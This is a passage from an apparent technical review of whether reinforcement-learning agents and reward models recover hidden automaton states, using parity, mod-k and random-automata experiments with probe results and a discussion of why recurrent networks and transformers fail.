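The parity task requires an even number of 1s at the end. The best policy succeeds 75% of the time, because it can make the count even whenever it controls the last step and has a 50% chance otherwise. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best rate. A2C, a simple training method, reached only 0.66 of the best rate, with a probe gap of 0.01, and five times as much training made almost no difference. PPO, a stronger method, reached about 0.8 of the best rate, with a probe gap between 0.13 and 0.20.

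Allchin also used a family of tasks called mod-k, in which the symbols form a binary number that has to be divisible by k. The state is the remainder so far. The table shows the results with PPO. The last column compares the probe gap with that of agents that were also trained to predict the true state.

| k | Share of the best success rate | Share of the reference probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
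| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The task is easy for k = 2 because the remainder is the last digit. For odd k, every earlier digit matters. A new digit b changes the remainder from r to 2r + b, modulo k, and different remainders always stay different. An automaton with this property for every symbol is called a permutation automaton. Parity is another example, since a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged.

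Allchin then trained agents on 153 new random automata with three to seven states, with five training runs each. An automaton failed the probe test if the probe closed, on average, less than half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy.

| Type of automaton | State not recovered | State recovered, low reward | State recovered, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
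| permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The failure rate was 83% for permutation automata and 40% for the others. A nonlinear probe and other failure thresholds gave nearly the same result. High reward without the state was rare, as only 2 of the 106 automata that failed the probe test had a success rate of at least 85% of the best possible.

Allchin proposes an explanation for the failures. In the parity task, a single random symbol later in the episode makes the final result equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the agent did before. Until the agent learns to respond to later symbols, the reward carries information about an early choice only if the agent controls every step that follows. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Allchin proves a similar exponential bound for other permutation automata in which random symbols thoroughly mix the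 states, but presents the explanation as a possible mechanism, not a proof that learning must fail.

### What carries over to reward models

These experiments trained agents on rewards, not reward models on comparisons, so the 83% failure rate doesn't apply to reward models. The proposed explanation doesn't directly apply either, because a reward model receives the whole label sequence, which determines the return if the memory is deterministic. Randomness in later labels therefore can't obscure the effect of earlier ones.

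A related difficulty remains if the judge cares only about the final parity of long random runs. Someone who knows every label but one has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. A network that tracks most of the run correctly therefore predicts no better than one that tracks none of it, so training has little partial progress to build on.

Rewards along the way make the problem easier. In a preliminary experiment by Early and colleagues, pressing a button switched on or off a hidden state that determined whether each step's value counted towards the return. The switch is a permutation automaton, like parity, but the recurrent network that adds up step rewards still learned it from the returns of a few thousand sequences of 10 to 20 steps, with a mean squared error of 0.021 per reward. Short runs should also help, since a run of one or two labels leaves little to track.

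The memory in the building isn't a permutation automaton, because picking up a key leads to "has key" from either state. That is encouraging, but 40% of Allchin's other automata also failed. A direct test would be to train a network on comparisons generated by a known reward machine, without giving it the machine's state, and then probe it for the states of the minimal machine. None of these four studies did this. Early and colleagues used returns, Kim and colleagues had no known machine, Alinejad and colleagues supplied the state, and Allchin trained agents.

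### Why a probe can fail

If a probe can't find a state, the data may not determine that state, the network may be unable to represent it, or training may have failed to find it.

The probes' failures were not due to unnecessary distinctions between states. Ten of Allchin's 153 automata contained equivalent states that the agent could reach. Allchin merged these, along with other states that made no difference to optimal play, and no automaton changed category when the probes were scored again.

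Some networks can't represent certain memories. Suppose a network's memory is a single number h, and reading a 1 changes it to ah + b, where a is positive. During a long run of 1s, h can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same, so it can't alternate to track whether the count of 1s is even or odd. If a = −1 and b = 0, h can track this by changing sign at each 1. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that a popular class of linear recurrent networks can't alternate in this way because their update matrices have only positive eigenvalues. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), certain other linear recurrent networks can recognise any regular language.

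Transformers have trouble with such memories too. In Allchin's tests, a plain transformer trained directly on the parity state was only 54% accurate on sequences longer than those in training. Direct training is a useful test because a network that can't learn the state from labels is unlikely to learn it from comparisons. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found that suitable linear recurrent networks could track permutations in computer code while transformers failed, but that the linear networks could do worse than nonlinear ones when some actions were hidden.

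If the data determine the state and the supervised ceiling is high, a network that fails to hold the state probably fails because of training. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for random automata that needs only one label for each whole sequence. It recovers the states that the automaton keeps returning to, up to renaming and merging. Data like these may therefore contain enough information to recover the states even when a network trained on them fails.

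More informative data can also make training easier. In one of Allchin's experiments on mod-5, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step that revealed the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. The agent's success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.90 of the best rate, and the probe gap rose from 0.14 to 0.38. Nobody can show a reward model the judge's memory state, but feedback at several points during a run could help in a similar way.
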